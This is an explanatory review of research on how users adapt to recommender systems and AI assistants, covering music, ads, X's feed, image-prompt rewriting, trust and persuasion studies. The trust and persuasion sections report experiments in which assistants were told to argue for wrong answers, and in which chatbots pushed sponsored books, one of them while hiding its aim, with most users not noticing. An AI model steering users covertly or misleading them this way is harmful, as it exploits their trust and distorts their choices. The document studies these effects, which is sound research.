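At each step $t$, the platform recommends an item $Z_t$, the user responds with some behaviour $B_t$, and the user gets enjoyment $U(Z_t, B_t)$. A naive user picks whatever response is best at that moment:

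$$B_t = \arg\max_B \, U(Z_t, B).$$

A strategic user picks a way of responding, $\sigma$, that brings the most enjoyment over all $T$ steps:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right].$$

The expected value depends on the user's beliefs, right or wrong, about which recommendations the algorithm will make after each response. If $T = 1$, there are no later recommendations to influence, so the two users behave identically.

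Suppose a listener enjoys an old pop song but doesn't want to hear old pop all evening. Hearing the song now is worth 3 points and skipping it is worth 0. Each later song is worth 2 points if the system offers a good mix and 1 point if it offers only old pop. The listener believes that the system will switch to only old pop if it detects any interest in this song.

| What the listener believes | Total from listening | Total from skipping | Best choice |
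|---|---|---|---|
| Only likes count, five more songs to come | 3 + 10 = 13 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Listen, without pressing "like" |
| Listening time counts, five more songs to come | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Skip |
| Listening time counts, one more song to come | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Listen |

The listener's taste is the same in every row. In the second row, the platform records a skip of a song the listener likes, so an offline benchmark built from the log would penalise a recommender for suggesting that song. The skip wrongly suggests that the listener dislikes the song, but it accurately reflects the mix of songs they want next. The same listener would behave differently with a new recommender that learned only from likes, if they knew about the change.

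### An experiment with random songs

To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. After they removed people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme results, 657 remained. Each person used the player for two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, so participants' behaviour did not affect what they heard, and only the instructions differed.

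In the first session, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, they told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave the rest no new information. At the start of the study, they had also told half of the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end. The other half heard only that the study was about what music people in general like.

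Participants who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times the 6.4 rated by those who thought listening time mattered. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. The group with no new information rated a number roughly halfway between the two. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song.

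Cen and colleagues argue that a demand effect, in which participants do what they think the researchers want, can't explain the results. The promise of recommendations changed behaviour even though it didn't mention any particular action, and each person saw only one version of it. People who were told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes, though their instructions hadn't mentioned either one. Participants under 35 also reacted to the promise differently from older ones, adding more quick skips.

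The effect of the promise is the strongest of these arguments. The age argument is weaker because the age groups differed statistically significantly only in quick skips. The researchers also cite changes in how much listening time varied between songs, but those changes weren't significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Hearing that likes matter had no clearly bigger effect on participants who expected recommendations than on those who didn't, which Cen and colleagues call surprising. If people rate songs to steer the system, the effect should be bigger for those who expect recommendations. Participants with nothing to gain may have acted out of habit from real platforms or followed what sounded like an instruction. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change what people do, but somewhat weaker evidence that they do it to get better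 recommendations.

The researchers also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. During the experiment itself, one person had liked a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands. Others browse privately or keep several YouTube accounts. The 47% figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have prompted people to report it.

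Steering can mislead a live test as well as an offline one. If a new recommender gets more likes, people may prefer its suggestions, or they may dislike them and press "like" more often to correct the recommender. The experiment doesn't show how common this is on real platforms, where people have to work out for themselves what the algorithm counts.

### Learning to ignore ads

A ten-minute session with a music player is too short to show how habits form. Google's search-advertising group studied users' habits over months, because people become less likely to click on ads in general after often seeing poor ones, and more likely to after seeing good ones. The company calls these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness.

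Running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't isolate user learning, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, because the immediate effect of a change also drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the site. This drift can easily be larger than the effect of learning. They instead compare people who see the same ads today but saw different ones in the past.

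One group sees the new version every day for about three months. On each of those days, the researchers also pick a fresh random sample from a large pool of people who normally see the old version, and show them the new version for that day only. Suppose that the new version adds more ads, with these invented results:

| Group | Version today | Usual version | Clicks per 100 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
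| Control | Old | Old | 5.0 |
| Fresh sample | New | Old | 4.8 |
| Fixed group | New | New | 4.4 |

The gap of 0.2 between the control group and the fresh sample is the immediate effect. The gap of 0.4 between the fresh sample and the fixed group is the learned effect, since both see the same version on the same day. If the new version shows 108 ads where the old one showed 100, total clicks rise from 5.0 to about 5.2 at first, but fall to about 4.8 once people have adapted. The change would therefore look beneficial in a short test, even though a long one would show that it reduces clicks.

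The researchers can check the learned effect by returning the fixed group to the old version and comparing it with the control group. Any remaining difference must come from what the fixed group saw earlier. This method is simpler, but it gives no results until the treatment ends.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along an approximately exponential curve. If such a curve has a time constant of 60 days, the share of the eventual change that has happened after $t$ days is

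$$1 - e^{-t/60},$$

which is 11% after a week and 78% after 90 days. The 60 days is only an illustration, but with anything close to it, a week-long A/B test would miss most of the learning.

In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and O'Brien report that users learned to click ads less (blindness) or more (sightedness) depending on the relevance of the ads they had seen or clicked and the quality of the pages those ads led to. Google used the results to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for both users and the business.

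The method identifies people by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser. People who delete their cookies drop out of the fixed group, so those who remain might be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues consider this an unlikely explanation of the results, partly because it wouldn't account for the link with ad quality.

### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

The clearest measurement of how wrong a short test can be comes from Pandora, an internet radio service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, plus a large control group, and kept each person at the same level throughout. The group with the most advertising heard 84% more ads per hour than the group with the least.

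The effect of extra ads on listening time grew for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off. A 10% increase in ads reduced listening time by about 0.2% in the early months and about 0.7% by the end. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

By the final month, about 40% of the lost listening came from people who had stopped using Pandora and 42% from people who listened on fewer days. Only 18% came from less listening on each active day. A test that measured session length would have missed most of the loss even if it had run for the full 21 months.

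Pandora's experiment doesn't isolate learning as well as Google's, because it had no fresh sample to compare with the long-exposed listeners. The growing effect could combine listeners slowly noticing the extra ads, their habits weakening, and more of them leaving for good. Separating these causes matters little for predicting the long-run effect of ads, but it would matter to a company that wanted to win those listeners back.

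Goli and colleagues also estimated the effects of ads from the same service's records without using the random assignment. These estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. For example, more ads appeared to reduce paid subscriptions, when in fact they led more people to pay for the ad-free version. The number of ads people hear varies with their age and city, which also affect how much they listen. Standard statistical corrections didn't remove this bias, even with an enormous log covering 21 months.

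How long a test needs to run depends on what it measures. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effects on listening once again took more than a year to settle, while the effects on subscriptions settled in less than six months.

### When the algorithm goes off

If a recommender changes people's habits or tastes, the effects could outlast the recommender. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on the social network X in the summer of 2023. At the time, X offered an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user followed. The researchers asked which feed people were using, then randomly assigned them to one of the two for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

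Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased their use of X, shifted their views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, and made them more likely to follow conservative political activists. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on their political views or the kinds of accounts they followed. This second group was about three times as large, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the difference. Neither switch affected which party people supported.

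Gauthier and colleagues conclude that early exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects. They attribute this to the new accounts that the algorithm leads people to follow, which remain in the feed after the algorithm is switched off. Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm increased the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 9 percentage points.

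However, the evidence for persistence comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began, not from switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits could contribute to it. A direct test would give chronological users the algorithm for seven weeks, take it away, and compare them some weeks later with people who never had it.

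If the explanation is right, part of the algorithm's lasting effect comes from the list of accounts the user follows, which would keep affecting the feed even if the user's tastes had returned to normal. Data from a chronological feed could then still reflect an algorithm that the user switched off months ago.

Lasting effects can also come from the recommender's own training. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. People behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. A company that looked only at users' behaviour might conclude that the campaign had changed their habits, when part of the change was in what the recommender showed them.

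### Rewriting prompts for a better model

With an LLM, people can adapt the request itself. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this adaptation matters with image generators. Each participant saw a picture and was asked to write at least ten prompts to reproduce it as closely as possible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt without showing them the changes. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

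The researchers then ran the prompts written for each model on the other. The table gives the average change in similarity to the target picture, compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

Using the better model with the old prompts produced 51% of the gain. The rest came from how people wrote prompts for the better model. Those prompts were 24% longer on average but helped little on DALL-E 2, which apparently couldn't use the extra detail.

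The even split is uncertain, because the published p-value for the prompting effect implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. Rewriting could account for much less than half of the gain or for most of it. The whole gain was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations. Each participant learned to use only one model, in a single session, so the experiment doesn't show how long-standing users adjust to an upgrade.

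A benchmark with fixed prompts would have measured only the 0.0084 and understated the benefit of the better model by about half. User adaptation can therefore make offline results too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. It can also change how models compare, because short, fixed prompts don't reveal the advantage of a model that handles detailed instructions well.

Automatic rewriting didn't replace what people learned to do. When GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts, it removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, often because it added irrelevant details or changed what the person meant. A shopping assistant that expands requests without telling users could have the same problem, although models newer than GPT-4 may follow users' intentions more closely.

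The task was much easier than shopping in one respect. Participants could see the target and compare each result with it, so they knew at once whether a new prompt had helped. A shopper who asks for a good tent has no such target and may not find out which wording works.

### Trusting an adviser that is usually wrong

Experiments on trust show the importance of feedback even more clearly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person, and the researchers recorded whether the person adopted its answer.

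In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an assistant. Those whose assistant had always been right adopted its final answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% for those whose assistant had always been wrong. The second group knew their assistant was unreliable, rating it 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said incorrect things, but most still accepted its advice. They had felt very unsure about the final question, which made them easy to persuade, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

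When the researchers didn't reveal the correct answers, an assistant's record made no clear difference to how often people adopted its answers. The paper's summary reports that they adopted a consistently wrong assistant's answer 48% of the time and a consistently right assistant's answer 38% of the time. Trust tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%).

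Jones and colleagues used reasoning questions with right answers, and the conversations were short. Recommendations give people different feedback. Someone who watches a recommended film knows whether they enjoyed it, but not whether they would have preferred one the assistant left out. With a laptop or a pension, they may not even know for years whether they are satisfied with it. We should therefore expect people to calibrate their trust better for films than for pensions, but Jones and colleagues didn't test this.

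A field study suggests that people's trust in an LLM's advice can fall after they act on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people through 182 conversations with LLMs over two weeks and asked them to rate some answers immediately and again later. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. People changed their minds after running suggested code, trying a recipe or checking another website. Ratings collected straight after an answer, as in most tests of chat assistants, may therefore be too high. But the sample was very small, and less than a tenth of the conversations were about shopping.

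### Persuasion that enters the log as preference

An assistant can also influence a choice directly. In the e-book experiments mentioned earlier, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) randomly selected a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored, so about 20% of choices would be sponsored books by chance.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share choosing one |
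|---|---|
| Placed near the top of search results | 22.4% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Actively promoted by a chatbot | 61.2% |
| Actively promoted, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Promoted by a chatbot that hid its intention | 40.7% |

The chat format alone made little difference, and the small drop after adding warnings and labels wasn't statistically significant. Only about 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot said they noticed any bias. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points.

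A log of these choices would record what people picked but perhaps not what the chatbot told them. With active persuasion, the sponsored fifth of the books received 61.2% of the choices. The average sponsored book would therefore look about six times as popular as the average unsponsored one, although sponsorship was assigned at random. As with exposure bias, an offline benchmark built from that log would reward a recommender for favouring sponsored books.

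These experiments each lasted one session, so they can measure persuasion but not adaptation. Over several months, shoppers might learn to discount an assistant's enthusiasm, as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. The low detection rates make it doubtful that this would happen quickly, because people can't easily learn to resist what they haven't noticed.

### What carries over to LLM-based recommenders

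Experiments that follow people through repeated use of an LLM-based recommender are hard to find. Most of the evidence on how users adapt comes from other systems, and some of it applies to LLM-based recommenders better than the rest.

| Evidence from | Why an LLM-based recommender might be similar | Why it might differ |
|---|---|---|
| A music player with random songs | People bring beliefs about algorithms to any system that seems to learn from them | A user can simply write "I like this song, but don't play more like it" |
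| Ads on Google and Pandora | Small annoyances or small benefits may take months to change habits | Ads interrupt what people came for, while recommendations are often what they came for |
| The feed on X | An assistant's memory could preserve old influences, as a list of followed accounts does | A shopping assistant rarely changes whose posts someone reads every day |
| Image generation | People write requests and see how the model responds | Shoppers have no target picture to compare with the result |
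| Reasoning questions | The adviser is the same kind of model | People know more about their own tastes than about physics |

The inference is strongest for the general claim that people change their behaviour in response to a system, and that short tests can miss this. Steering requires only that users believe their actions affect later recommendations. If an assistant has no memory and users know this, they have nothing to steer, and the strategic model predicts naive behaviour. The effect sizes don't transfer. The Pandora result doesn't imply that a one-month test of a shopping assistant would be wrong by a factor of three, or even wrong in the same direction.

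A shop could measure adaptation directly by combining two of these designs. It would give a fixed group of customers a new assistant for six months and, each day, let a fresh random sample of other customers use it for that day only. A difference between the two groups on the same day would come from earlier use of the assistant. Part of that difference might come from the assistant's stored memory of regular customers, so the shop would also need to turn memory off for a random half of the fixed group. It could then take requests for similar products from the first and last months and run them on one unchanged model. If the later requests led to better recommendations, customers had learned how to ask. The shop could judge the recommendations by having customers rate the products after using them for a while, since a rating given right after the chat might reflect only how convincing the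 assistant was.
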